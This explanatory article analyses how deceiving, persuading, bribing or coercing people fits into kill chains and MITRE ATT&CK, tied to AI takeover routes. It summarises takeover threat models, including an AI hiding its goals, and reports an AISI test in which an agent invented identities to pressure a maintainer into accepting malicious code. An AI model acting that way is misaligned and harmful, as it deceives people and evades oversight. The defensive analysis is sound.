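# Where the manipulation of people enters multi-stage attacks: kill chains, MITRE ATT&amp;CK and routes to AI takeover

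## What staged attack models are and why they matter for AI takeover

A staged attack model describes an attack as a set of stages or purposes. Security analysts use such models to work out what an attacker has done and still has to do, and where a defence would help. The best-known models come from computer network defence, but many attacks on networks depend on a person opening an attachment, resetting a password or approving a payment.

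Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI often sort the ways AI systems might seize control from people into persuasion, cyberattack and weapons. Attacks on ordinary companies already combine persuasion and cyberattack, as a small example shows.

### An invented attack on a company

Harrow Freight is an imaginary haulage company with 400 employees. Somebody wants its customer contracts, which list what each client pays.

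The attacker first reads Harrow's website, its employees' public profiles and a conference programme, and learns the names of a payroll clerk and the firm that runs Harrow's IT help desk. The attacker then phones the help desk, pretending to be the clerk and claiming to be locked out of her account on the day salaries are due. The help desk worker resets the password and the attacker logs in. This is initial access, the stage at which an attacker first gets into the target's systems.

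The clerk's account gives access to little beyond the payroll software. But one of Harrow's servers runs a program with a known flaw that Harrow never fixed, and the attacker exploits it to obtain an administrator's permissions. Analysts call this privilege escalation, which means gaining more permissions than the attacker's first account or process has. The attacker then begins lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised account or machine to others inside the target. This continues until the attacker controls the finance director's account and can see the server that holds the contracts. Attackers often have to pass through several systems and accounts, according to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Some install their own remote access tools, while others use legitimate passwords and the network's built-in tools, which can be harder to notice.

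The last obstacle is that a sales manager has to approve any bulk export of contracts. The attacker writes to the manager from the finance director's account, saying that the auditors need the files by five o'clock, and the manager approves. The attacker then takes the files out of the target's systems, which is called exfiltration.

These four terms are standard. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, defines each by what the attacker is trying to do. In initial access, the attacker is trying to get into a network, and in exfiltration, to steal data. A stage therefore has the same name whether the attacker gets through it by fooling somebody or by exploiting a machine.

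A step in an attack is human if it succeeds only when the attacker deceives, persuades, bribes or coerces a person, and technical if it does not depend on that. The Harrow attack has two human steps, the telephone call and the message to the sales manager, and five technical ones. Reading about the staff is technical because, although it concerns people, it fools no one. Logging in with the clerk's password is also technical, even though the attacker could not have done it without the call.

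### Deception, persuasion, bribery and coercion

Security professionals would classify both of the attacker's human steps as social engineering, which means influencing a person to do something that helps an attacker, such as revealing a password or approving a request. Every definition in the *social engineering* entry of the glossary published by NIST, the US standards agency, requires tricking or deceiving someone. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) is broader. It covers influencing users to grant access, approve changes, disclose sensitive information or carry out the attacker's instructions, and the methods it lists include slow trust-building, manufactured urgency and threats of repercussions for people who refuse. MITRE's definition therefore includes a threat the attacker means to carry out, while NIST's definitions do not. The broader definition is more useful here because attackers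 can obtain passwords through threats as well as lies.

Within the wider sense of manipulation, it helps to distinguish deception, persuasion, bribery and coercion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and persuasion as the ability to convince others to take certain actions or hold certain beliefs. Persuasion can therefore be honest. For example, an attacker might convince a Harrow employee, truthfully, that the company overcharges hospitals and that the public ought to see the contracts. Bribery offers the person a benefit. Kiener's *Coercion*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what someone does.

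Philosophers dispute the border between inducement and coercion. Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, quotes H. J. McCloskey for the usual view, that coercion works through threats and that bribes and other inducements are not coercion. Stevens argues that coercion does not require a threat. According to the entry *Coercive Wage Offers*, most twentieth-century scholars tied coercion to threats and held that offers cannot coerce, but some then tried to defend the idea of a coercive offer. The two sides would disagree about whether an attacker who offers to clear a desperate employee's debts is coercing the employee. The usual view is enough for analyzing attacks. On that view, a bribe gives the target another option, while a threat makes refusal worse than it was before the attacker appeared.

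The four means call for different defences. If Harrow's help desk calls employees back on a number it already has, it will catch an impostor. The check does nothing about a bribed help desk worker, who already knows who is calling. It also does little about an employee who has come to believe that leaking the contracts is right.

"Manipulation" is the least precise of these terms. Philosophers usually distinguish it from coercion and rational persuasion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains, but they disagree about what it is. Some treat it as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery, and others as pressure, which would include nagging and guilt trips that the victim can see plainly. Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) places it alongside the neighbouring concepts of rational persuasion, deception and coercion. Talking about human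 steps avoids this dispute. Whether the message about the auditors was trickery, pressure or both, the export would have stopped there if the sales manager had said no.

### From air force targeting to network defence

The idea of a kill chain is older than its use in computing. US military doctrine divides an attack on a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A force detects something that may be worth attacking, confirms what and exactly where it is, and keeps it in view. It then selects a weapon and obtains approval (the step called "target"), strikes, and checks the result. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives "kill chain" as the colloquial name for this sequence.

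*Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, traces the wording to a speech in October 1996. General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that early in the next century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves". The phrase became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later. The article gives an example from the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. A U-2 reconnaissance aircraft could turn aside to photograph a new location and send the images to California, where analysts studied them. The images then went to a command centre in Vicenza, Italy, where officers decided whether to strike and passed the target's details to aircraft already circling nearby. The whole process sometimes took as little as 12 minutes, and a failure at any step would have left those aircraft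 with nothing to attack.

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, applied the military kill chain to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). The military doctrine was written for attackers, but they wrote for defenders. They observed that the military process is a chain "because any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process", and reasoned that since an intruder has to complete every stage, a defender can stop the attempt at any one of them.

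Stages help defenders organise their work. For each stage, a company can list the tools it has to detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy the attacker's activity, and the gaps in the list suggest where to spend money. Stages also help analysts infer the rest of an attack from one part of it. If an alarm goes off late in the chain, the earlier stages must have succeeded, so analysts can work backwards to find out how. If a filter stops an attack early, they can take the captured material apart to learn what would have come next.

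Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with a case from their own company, Lockheed Martin. In March 2009 its incident team caught two emails, sent a day apart, with attachments disguised as documents about aerospace and missile defence conferences. A third email arrived almost three weeks later, with a new sender, new recipients and new bait. Its attachment exploited a PowerPoint flaw unknown to Microsoft and the defenders, so a defence that relied on recognising known flaws would have missed it. But the attackers had sent it through the same internet address as the second email, and it carried the same installer and backdoor (a program that gives an intruder a way back in) as both earlier emails. The defenders recognised the overlap and blocked the attack. This is a single success that the company chose from its own files, so it shows how the reasoning works but is weak evidence of how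 often it succeeds.

Real operations also don't always follow the stages in order. U.S. Air Force doctrine describes its own six steps as iterative and sometimes parallel. For example, a crew that loses track of a target may have to fix its position or find it again. Intruders can also return to earlier stages. Breaking the chain defeats one attempt, but they can try again, as the senders of the 2009 emails did when they made three attempts in three weeks.

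Two staged attack models dominate the field. The Lockheed Martin kill chain divides an intrusion into seven ordered stages, from researching the target to carrying out the attacker's goal. MITRE ATT&CK, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* dates to 2013, is a public knowledge base of attackers' behaviour. It sorts actions by tactic (the attacker's purpose, such as gaining initial access) and technique (a way of achieving it, such as phishing), but does not put the tactics in a fixed order.

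### AI takeover and its three routes

An AI takeover is a scenario in which misaligned AI systems gain decisive control that people cannot reverse. "Misaligned" has several meanings in AI research. The relevant one, from *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), is that a system optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The accompanying fear is that it would hide its real objective until people could no longer interfere. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) tells a hypothetical story in which an AI system gathers resources and influence, and attempts a takeover only once it can confidently overpower humanity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens.

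Writers often group AI takeover scenarios into routes according to the main means used. On the persuasion route, AI systems achieve their goals by influencing people. Bengio and colleagues' *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that sways elections through social media, and another that wins over a dictator by offering technological or political advantages. By the distinctions above, the deal with the dictator is closer to bribery. On the cyberattack route, AI systems might attack critical infrastructure, and on the weapons route they might create new biological weapons. *AI Emergency Preparedness* includes both possibilities but warns that the exact form of a takeover attempt is very uncertain.

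The three concerns are less separate than their names suggest. The website TakeOverBench, which tracks dangerous AI capabilities, includes skill at cyberattacks among the requirements of both its persuasion scenario and its weapons scenario.

An incident from the summer of 2026 raises the same difficulty on a small scale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a technical cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure the human maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is outside tests like this one, or how far the agent took the situation to be fictional. The attempt is also hard to classify, because it could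 count as a cyberattack that needed a person's approval or as an attempt to persuade someone to accept malicious code.

Whether an operation that needs both human and technical steps counts as persuasion-led or cyber-led depends on the test used. The Harrow attack was a cyber operation by a count of steps, since five of the seven were technical, but social engineering if classified by the step that let the attacker in. A third test is which steps the attacker could not have done any other way, and its result depends on Harrow's systems. If the company's login page had contained a flaw like the one on its server, the attacker could have skipped the telephone call, and an administrator's permissions might have been enough to switch off the rule about exports. On a better-maintained network, the help desk might have been the attacker's only way in.

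The choice of label also affects what people prepare for. A government that expects takeover by persuasion will measure how persuasive AI systems are, and one that expects takeover by cyberattack will measure how well they break into computers. If a takeover would need both abilities, a safeguard against either one might stop it. If either ability would be enough, each government is unprepared for the route it didn't expect.

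## Kill chains and the stage at which a person is deceived

The attacker who telephoned Harrow's help desk got in without any malicious software. The Lockheed Martin kill chain has no obvious place for that call, because it is based on the assumption that an intruder has to build a harmful file and get it into the target's network. One later author added a stage for deception to the technical chain, and others drew up separate kill chains for the deception itself.

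### People in the original kill chain

Hutchins and colleagues divide an intrusion into seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance. The attacker researches and chooses targets, for example by collecting email addresses and social relationships from conference proceedings and mailing lists.
2. Weaponization. The attacker combines an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) with a program that gives remote access, and packs both into a file such as a PDF.
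3. Delivery. The attacker sends the file to the target. The advanced attackers that Lockheed Martin observed from 2004 to 2010 mostly used email attachments, websites and USB drives.
4. Exploitation. The attacker's code runs on the victim's machine.
5. Installation. The code installs a backdoor, so that the attacker can stay.
6. Command and control. The machine contacts the attacker's server, and the attacker can now operate it by hand.
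7. Actions on objectives. The attacker does what the intrusion was for. Usually this means copying data out, but it can also mean altering data or moving on to other machines.

Deceiving people is not one of the seven stages. It comes up only in a remark about exploitation, where Hutchins and colleagues note that attackers usually exploit a software flaw but could "more simply exploit the users themselves". An attacker who can talk somebody into running a program does not need a flaw. Exploitation can therefore be a human or a technical step, and an analyst who records only that it took place leaves out which it was. Defenders need to know, because a software update can fix a flaw but does not stop a person from willingly running the program.

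People also appear as defenders. In the paper's list of defences for each stage, 21 of the 22 entries are technical measures such as firewalls, patches and audit logs. The other is the "vigilant user", who may detect the attack at delivery. This is often the same person the attacker hopes to exploit one stage later. An employee reading a false email either notices that something is wrong with it or opens the attachment.

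Spitzner argues in *Leveraging the Human to Break the Cyber Kill Chain* that companies neglect their employees as a defence. He writes that every kill chain diagram he has seen relies on technology to stop attackers. This is a fair description of the original list, except that the list includes the vigilant user. He looks for things employees could do at each of the seven stages. They can publish less about themselves to make reconnaissance harder, and recognise and report phishing at delivery. Even after a successful exploit, an employee who notices it and reports it quickly acts as what he calls a "human sensor". He finds nothing they can do about weaponization, which happens out of their sight, and little that would prevent command and control. Spitzner is an instructor at SANS, a security training organisation, and he gives no figures on how often employees notice an intrusion.

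The three emails that Lockheed Martin intercepted in March 2009 illustrate how hard it can be for a vigilant user to spot an attack. The sender of the first used the name of a real employee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics and wrote to only five people, each of whom had received similar emails before. The attached PDF would have installed a backdoor while showing the reader a genuine form copied from the institute's website, so that nothing seemed wrong. The second email came from the same address and used another genuine document. Both files exploited a flaw that Adobe had already announced but did not fix until 10 March, a week after the first email, so keeping software up to date would not have stopped either one.

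The third email no longer mentioned conferences. Its subject line was "Celebrities Without Makeup" and its body was empty. The attackers changed their story each time but kept the tools that made their attacks recognizable. Writing a new story takes much less skill and work than building a new backdoor. An employee warned about fake conference papers would have had no particular reason to suspect a message about celebrities, except perhaps that it was irrelevant to work.

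### Whether the stages come in a fixed order

Hutchins and colleagues conclude from their model that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary", where a mitigation is any measure that blocks or hinders a step. This conclusion follows if attackers need all seven stages and cannot get around a blocked one.

The paper argues that companies should have several layers of defence, because any one of them might be the one that works. It illustrates this with three attempts from one campaign, spread over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a new exploit in the captured material. In March the attackers reuse the exploit but change the packaging and the means of delivery, and so get past the defences that had worked in December. By June the defenders have measures in place at every stage from weaponization to command and control.

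But defensive layers help only at stages the attacker passes through. Harrow's attacker had a working password, and so built no harmful file, delivered nothing and installed no backdoor. Scanning attachments would not have changed the attack, even if Harrow had spent its whole security budget on it.

Pols, in *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, a master's thesis for Leiden University, combined the Lockheed Martin kill chain with ATT&CK to make what he called the Unified Kill Chain. It has 18 stages in three groups:

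- Getting in: reconnaissance, resource development (preparing tools and infrastructure), delivery, social engineering, exploitation, persistence (keeping access), defence evasion, and command and control.
- Moving through the network: pivoting (using a compromised machine to reach others behind it), discovery (finding out what is there), privilege escalation, execution, credential access (obtaining passwords or their equivalent) and lateral movement.
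- Reaching the goal: collection, exfiltration, impact (disrupting or destroying systems and data) and objectives.

Social engineering is the fourth stage and covers manipulating people into unsafe actions. The stages are numbered in their typical order, but attackers can depart from it. Pols developed the model through case studies of attacks by Fancy Bear, a Russian group also called APT28, and by the red team of the security company Fox-IT, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission. In those cases the attackers skipped, repeated and reordered stages. An attacker who skips a stage avoids every defence the company has placed there, so a single mitigation may never take effect.

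Some of these cases came from Pols's own employer, Fox-IT, where he is listed as a technical lead in the ethical hacking team (*Paul Pols*, a speaker profile from the BSidesLV security conference). Hönö (2023) provides a more independent test in *From Moonlight Maze to Solarwinds*, a master's thesis for the University of Jyväskylä in Finland. Working from published reports, Hönö used the 18 stages to reconstruct 13 attack sequences for each of three groups linked to the Russian state, APT28, APT29 and Turla.

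One of the APT28 sequences comes from a 2018 document by Robert Mueller, the US special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. The sequence's first four steps are the model's first four, ending with social engineering. But the attackers were phishing for passwords, so their fifth step was credential access, which is thirteenth in the model. Next came execution, command and control, and more credential access. Hönö records no exploitation in the sequence. In four other APT28 sequences, the attackers also got in by convincing the victim to do something unsafe, without exploiting a flaw.

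In a stranger case, the group Turla registered an expired domain name that a common piece of malware still used. The malware had already infected the victims, so delivery came before preparation. Turla did not have to deceive those victims to reach them.

The stages missing from these sequences are weak evidence against the fixed sequence, because they probably reflect gaps in the reports, many of which describe a piece of malware rather than a whole incident. Only two of the 13 APT28 sequences begin with reconnaissance, for example, yet attackers who aim emails at particular people must first have found out whom to write to. Hönö also inferred some stages from what a program was known to do. However, gaps cannot explain a stage that occurs twice or a phished password that takes the place of an exploit, and both contradict the fixed sequence.

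Microsoft attributes the mismatch to changes in attackers' tactics since the first kill chain appeared. It says that attackers no longer follow every stage and that the security industry developed new models in response. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Hutchins and colleagues already knew in 2011 that an attacker could exploit users instead of software. Their conclusion holds in a narrower form, which is that a defender can stop an attempt by blocking one step if the attacker needs that step and has no substitute for it. Their advice about watching for reused tools still holds because it depends on attackers' habits, not on the order of the stages.

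### Kill chains for the deception itself

A kill chain with a separate stage for social engineering shows where an attacker deceives somebody, but not why the victim complies. In *Cyber Social Engineering Kill Chain*, Montañez Rodriguez and Xu (2022) set out to address that question by connecting the stages of deception in detail to the psychology it exploits. The former hacker Kevin Mitnick and William Simon had already described a cycle in which the attacker does research, builds trust, exploits it and uses the information obtained. *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (2022) had also applied the phrase "attack kill chain" to social engineering, on the view that deception exploits the same psychology online as in person and differs in how the two sides communicate.

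They start from the distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. A person reading a message thinks intuitively until something conflicts with what they expect. An attack can succeed in two ways. The victim may notice no conflict, because the message looks like any other. Or the victim may notice that something is wrong and explain it away, perhaps because the promised reward seems worth the risk. The second possibility helps explain how people can knowingly fall for a scam. It also suggests that training employees to spot oddities will protect only some of them, since others will notice and carry on.

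The paper then links techniques to six psychological constructs: trust, framing, persuasion, deception, risk acceptance and attention. For example, fake websites deceive people, urgent wording captures their attention, and rewards and promised favours, which come close to bribery, make a risk seem acceptable. None of the techniques is an open threat. An attacker who blackmailed Harrow's payroll clerk would be coercing her, and the six constructs would not explain why she gave in.

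The kill chain that Montañez Rodriguez and Xu build on this has four stages, containing ten tactics in ATT&CK's sense of an attacker's purposes:

- Pre-stage: define the goal, gather information, select a target.
- Resource development: invent a scenario, build whatever makes it believable (such as a website), write the message.
- Execution: make contact, keep the victim engaged.
- Exploitation: use the victim's compliance to get a foothold in a network, or take the money or information and end the contact.

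Six of the ten tactics come before the attacker contacts anybody. They are technical steps under the definition used here, even though their whole purpose is to prepare a deception, and the human step begins only at the execution stage. A defender who looked only for signs of manipulation would miss more than half of the chain.

Montañez Rodriguez and Xu apply the model to a LinkedIn recruitment scam that other researchers had documented. The attackers copied the website of a real construction company, posed as its hiring managers and advertised for project managers at a salary of $105,000 to $160,000. LinkedIn automatically showed the advertisement to suitable candidates, so the victims contacted the attackers first, through a site they trusted. The attackers asked for a CV, then for passport and travel details, supposedly to arrange an interview in person, and finally for money to cover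 the journey. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, in which small requests make a person more likely to agree to a large one. Once the money arrived, the attackers broke off contact.

The ten tactics describe the scam well, but it involved no network break-in, since the attackers only wanted money and documents from job seekers. The case therefore doesn't test establishing a foothold, the one tactic that connects this kill chain to a technical intrusion. It is also the paper's only case, and the authors say more are needed. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out the victim's condition, such as stress or workload, and the place where the exchange happens, so it would not distinguish a clerk at the end of an exhausting payday from the same clerk after a holiday. The model also keeps the older idea that each stage builds on the success of the one before, although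 it draws on ATT&CK, which puts its tactics in no fixed order.

Katos, Rosenorn-Lanng and colleagues (2025), in *So, I climbed to the top of the pyramid of pain*, divide the deception more finely. Their Human Layer Kill Chain has eight stages:

1. Target profiling
2. Human vulnerability assessment
3. Personalised attack design
4. Trust establishment
5. Emotional triggering
6. Sustained engagement
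7. Action manipulation
8. Operational cleanup

The attacker prepares during the first three stages and begins to work on the victim at the fourth. Emotional triggering means provoking a feeling, such as fear, curiosity or compassion, that overrides careful thought. In action manipulation, the victim hands over a password or makes a payment. In the cleanup, the attacker removes evidence and may try to make victims doubt their own memory of the events. The paper addresses AI-assisted attacks and describes ways AI could help at every stage. It supports this mostly with general observations, such as that phishing emails have become better at manipulating people.

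Their more original idea is to set this chain at right angles to the Lockheed Martin one, so that each step in an attack has a position on a plane, given by its technical stage and its human stage. The two human steps in the Harrow attack would both count as action manipulation, but they differ on the technical axis. The call to the help desk belongs around exploitation, and the message to the sales manager belongs with actions on objectives. The step involving the flawed server would fall in what Katos and colleagues call the zero-click zone, the part of the plane for technical steps that need no interaction from a user.

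Investigators may put a step in the zero-click zone because the attacker deceived nobody, or because the investigators have not yet worked out where the step belongs on the human axis. This ambiguity matters early in an investigation, when a security team needs to know whether anyone was deceived, because a deceived employee may still be in touch with the attacker.

To show how the plane works, Katos and colleagues plot a romance scam, a ransomware attack and a business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a colleague or supplier. They also suggest how long different scams last and which stage is critical. Technical support scams take up to 48 hours and depend on emotional triggering. Business email compromise takes 2 to 14 days and depends on establishing trust, and romance scams take 3 to 18 months and depend on sustained engagement. If figures like these were right,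 a response team could use them to judge how quickly it had to act, but they are offered as an example, with no data cited. The closest the researchers came to testing the plane was a training session in which people played "phishing bingo", looking for psychological techniques in a set of emails. Everyone could take part without earlier training, which suggests the vocabulary is easy to learn but doesn't show whether real attacks follow the eight stages. Katos and colleagues leave empirical studies to future work.

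### One social engineering stage or several

The four models give the human step very different amounts of room.

| Model | Stages | Place of the human step | Order of stages | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin kill chain | 7 | An alternative to a software exploit at the fourth stage; a user may also detect the attack at the third | Fixed, with every stage required | One company's own cases |
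| Unified Kill Chain | 18, in three groups | A separate fourth stage | Attackers may skip, repeat or reorder stages | The author's case studies, and Hönö's 39 sequences |
| Cyber Social Engineering Kill Chain | 4, containing ten tactics | The third stage, with the results in the fourth | Each stage builds on the one before | One recruitment scam |
| Human Layer Kill Chain | 8 | From the fourth stage onwards | A sequence that runs alongside the technical one | Illustrative examples |

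Katos and colleagues object that the Unified Kill Chain confines all human involvement to its fourth stage, social engineering. They point out that a ransomware attacker may get in without fooling anyone but succeeds only if the victim pays, which happens in the last stage. A romance scammer has to keep a relationship going for months. They argue that an analyst can't describe either attack properly with only one early stage for social engineering.

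A stage can occur more than once, however. In the numbering of the Unified Kill Chain, the Harrow attack runs roughly 1, 4, 13, 5, 11, 14, 4, 16. The attacker researched the staff (1), made the telephone call (4) and obtained the clerk's password (13). They then exploited the flawed server (5) to gain an administrator's permissions (11), spread to other accounts (14), wrote to the sales manager (4) and removed the files (16). The second 4, just before exfiltration, shows that the attacker still needed a person late in the attack to get the files out.

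Hönö's sequences also contain repeats. Several for APT29 include social engineering two or three times, which Hönö suggests makes up for the group's relatively rare use of exploits. But the repeats do not capture the late human contact that Katos and colleagues have in mind. In all 13 APT28 sequences, social engineering occurs only before the attackers first connect to their command and control server. For APT29, the examples of social engineering include decoy documents that distract the victim while a malicious program starts, so a second occurrence may come from the same email as the first.

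These groups mostly wanted to steal information quietly, so perhaps they needed nobody's help once they were inside. The published reports emphasize malware and may have left out later conversations. Analysts who expect social engineering at the fourth stage may also stop looking for it after that. The sequences don't show which explanation is right. The last would be a fair criticism of the model, even though its rules allow a stage to be repeated.

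The ransom example also shows a separate problem with how the stage is defined. A company that pays an extortionist may have carefully decided that paying is the least bad option. "Manipulating people into unsafe actions" describes that decision poorly, however many times the stage occurs. A definition of social engineering that includes threats, as MITRE's does, would cover it.

Separate human chains also require repetition. The Human Layer Kill Chain follows one victim from profiling to cleanup, but Harrow's attacker deceived two people with different stories, and the second story was believable because it came from an account the attacker had captured after the first. An analyst would have to go through the chain's eight stages twice and then explain how the two passes connect. The finer stages are more useful for a long scam with a single victim, where a string of 4s covering 18 months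 would record almost nothing. For an intrusion with two or three brief contacts, a repeated social engineering stage gives defenders most of what they need, as long as they keep looking for it after the attacker has got in.

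## Where MITRE ATT&amp;CK files the manipulation of people

An analyst who records the Harrow attack in ATT&CK chooses a tactic and a technique for the help desk call based on what the attacker was trying to achieve with it, rather than assigning the call to a numbered stage. This choice is hard for manipulation because MITRE has spread the techniques that depend on a person across seven tactics, and one phone call can fit several of them.

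### A catalogue sorted by purpose

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". The entry for a technique has a definition, examples of groups and malware that have used it, and usually advice on prevention and detection. The entry for impersonation, for example, lists the criminal groups LAPSUS$ and Scattered Spider, which both targeted help desks, and the North Korean group Kimsuky, which has posed as a Japanese diplomat.

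ATT&CK catalogues techniques that have already been observed, so it lags behind attackers. MITRE's *User Execution* (2025) describes a trick in which a website shows a fake error message or a fake CAPTCHA and tells the visitor to paste a command into their own computer. MITRE added an entry for this trick in March 2025, but security companies had been reporting it since at least 2024. The lack of an ATT&CK technique for some kind of manipulation is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't use it.

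MITRE publishes separate versions of ATT&CK for company networks, mobile phones and industrial control systems. The current version for company networks, which MITRE calls "enterprise", has 15 tactics: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, stealth, defense impairment, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact.

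These are the columns of MITRE's matrix, and they only group techniques by purpose, although MITRE normally prints them in roughly that order, which makes the matrix look like a kill chain. MITRE's *User Execution* (2018) notes that attackers often get a user to run something shortly after initial access, but that this can also happen at other points, such as when an intruder leaves a file in a shared folder and hopes somebody will click on it. ATT&CK doesn't record how the steps of one attack connect. MITRE has a separate format for that, called Attack Flow.

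The current version of ATT&CK is v20, released on 13 October 2026. According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the enterprise part of v20 contains 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, which are narrower forms of a technique. Six months earlier there were 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques.

### Techniques that depend on a person

The table lists the main techniques in which an attacker needs somebody's cooperation, with MITRE's reference numbers.

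| Technique | Tactic | What the attacker needs a person to do |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing for Information (T1598), including by voice | Reconnaissance | Reveal a password or other useful information |
| Phishing (T1566), including by voice | Initial access | Open an attachment, follow a link or otherwise let the attacker in |
| User Execution (T1204) | Execution | Run a malicious file or command |
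| Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation (T1621) | Credential access | Approve a login that somebody else started |
| Internal Spearphishing (T1534) | Lateral movement | Trust a message from a colleague's captured account |
| Social Engineering (T1684) | Stealth | Grant access, approve a change, disclose information or follow instructions |
| Impersonation (T1684.001) | Stealth | Do something for a person or organisation they wrongly believe they are dealing with |
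| Financial Theft (T1657) | Impact | Send money or pay a ransom, although some thieves need nobody's help |

All of these remain in v20, whose release notes list no withdrawn enterprise techniques. The tactics shown for user execution, impersonation and financial theft come from v20. The other tactics come from earlier records, but MITRE's summary of the October changes mentions no moves between tactics.

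MITRE lists phishing twice because it separates phishing by what the attacker wants. In MITRE's *Phishing for Information* (2020), the objective is "gathering data from the victim rather than executing malicious code". In MITRE's *Phishing* (2020), the attacker wants access to the victim's systems, typically by running malicious code on them.

MITRE files the phone calls in C0027, a Scattered Spider campaign, under two different tactics. In all of them, the callers pretended to be IT staff. MITRE files the calls that sent victims to a password-capturing website under the voice form of phishing for information, which belongs to reconnaissance. It files the calls that had victims download a tool letting the group control their computers remotely under the voice form of phishing, which belongs to initial access. An employee trained to recognise the pretence would have had the same chance of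 stopping either kind of call.

MITRE also separates a message from what the recipient does with it. An email with a malicious attachment is phishing, and opening the attachment is user execution. So even an ordinary successful deception can count as two techniques under two tactics.

MITRE's "user execution" technique includes cases where the user willingly helps the attacker. MITRE lists LAPSUS$ there because the group recruited employees and contractors who handed over their passwords and approved the resulting login prompts, or installed remote management software. MITRE's *LAPSUS$* (2022) puts the group's payments to employees, suppliers and business partners for passwords under another technique, which concerns compromised email accounts. An analyst looking for bribery therefore has to search techniques that MITRE wrote mainly for other conduct.

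Repeated login prompts are harder to place among the means of influence. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a tap on a phone. MITRE's *Multi-Factor Authentication Request Generation* (2022) describes attackers who already have the password and trigger prompts repeatedly until the user accepts one, a result known as "MFA fatigue". *Multiple Failed Mfa Requests*, a test dataset from the security software company Splunk, lists the tactic as credential access. The user may believe the prompt is genuine, in which case the attacker has deceived them. Or they may know something is wrong and approve it to stop the phone buzzing, in which case the attack would be closer to nagging than to trickery.

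Coercion appears most clearly under impact, the tactic for disrupting or damaging the target. MITRE's *Financial Theft* (2023) covers extortion, social engineering and what MITRE calls technical theft in a single technique. Its examples include ShinyHunters, a group that phoned, texted and emailed employees of its victims to demand Bitcoin within 72 hours, and RedLine Stealer, a malicious program that collects data from cryptocurrency wallets. Unlike ShinyHunters, RedLine Stealer doesn't need anyone to give in, as long as it is running on the right machine. A reader therefore can't tell from the financial theft label whether an incident included a human step.

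### Privilege escalation and exfiltration

Neither privilege escalation nor exfiltration appears in the table. MITRE's *Enterprise Framework* (2023), a poster of the whole matrix as of that April, lists 13 techniques for privilege escalation and nine for exfiltration, none of them defined by manipulating a person. MITRE says attackers commonly gain higher permissions through system weaknesses, misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. In April 2026, MITRE added a technique for social engineering and filed it under stealth. The closest to an exception is Elevated Execution with Prompt, a sub-technique of privilege escalation in which a malicious program prompts a Mac user for an administrator's password.

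Attackers do manipulate people for both purposes, so this gap comes from how MITRE files techniques. LAPSUS$ persuaded help desks to reset the passwords of privileged accounts, which gave the group more permissions. MITRE files those calls under reconnaissance and stealth. At Harrow, an analyst would record the transfer of the files under exfiltration. For the message that persuaded the sales manager to approve the transfer, the analyst would have to choose internal spearphishing, which is under lateral movement, or impersonation, which is under stealth.

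A company that uses the matrix as a checklist could miss the manager. Its security team might put a control in place against every technique in the exfiltration column and still leave the export rule under the control of one busy person who can be reached by email. To find the human steps that lead to exfiltration, the team would have to ask who is allowed to lift each technical barrier.

### How social engineering became a technique

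ATT&CK had no technique called Social Engineering until MITRE added one in v19, in April 2026. The main change in that version was to split the old Defense Evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Roughly, Stealth covers hiding from a security tool, and Defense Impairment covers switching it off.

MITRE numbered the new technique T1684, placed it under Stealth, and gave it two sub-techniques, Impersonation and Email Spoofing. Both had been separate techniques under Defense Evasion. MITRE's older record of LAPSUS$ lists Impersonation under its former number, T1656.

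A phone call meant to get an attacker into a network falls under Stealth, apparently because MITRE's definition describes attackers influencing users "while minimizing technical indicators". An exploit may crash a program or start an unfamiliar process, and security software can look for both. When a help desk worker resets a password for an attacker, the log shows an authorised employee doing a routine part of the job.

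That is a good reason to treat social engineering as stealthy, but it fits badly with a catalogue sorted by purpose. Harrow's attacker telephoned the help desk to get in, not to hide, and leaving few traces was a side effect of going through an employee. The results MITRE's definition lists, such as unauthorised access, correspond to purposes that mostly have their own tactics. Filing T1684 under several tactics would have reflected this better, but it would also have made the matrix more crowded.

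The new technique also doesn't contain the older ones. MITRE writes that it "may include" patterns such as phishing, but phishing still has its own number and tactic. An analyst can reasonably label the same deceptive call as phishing, social engineering, or both.

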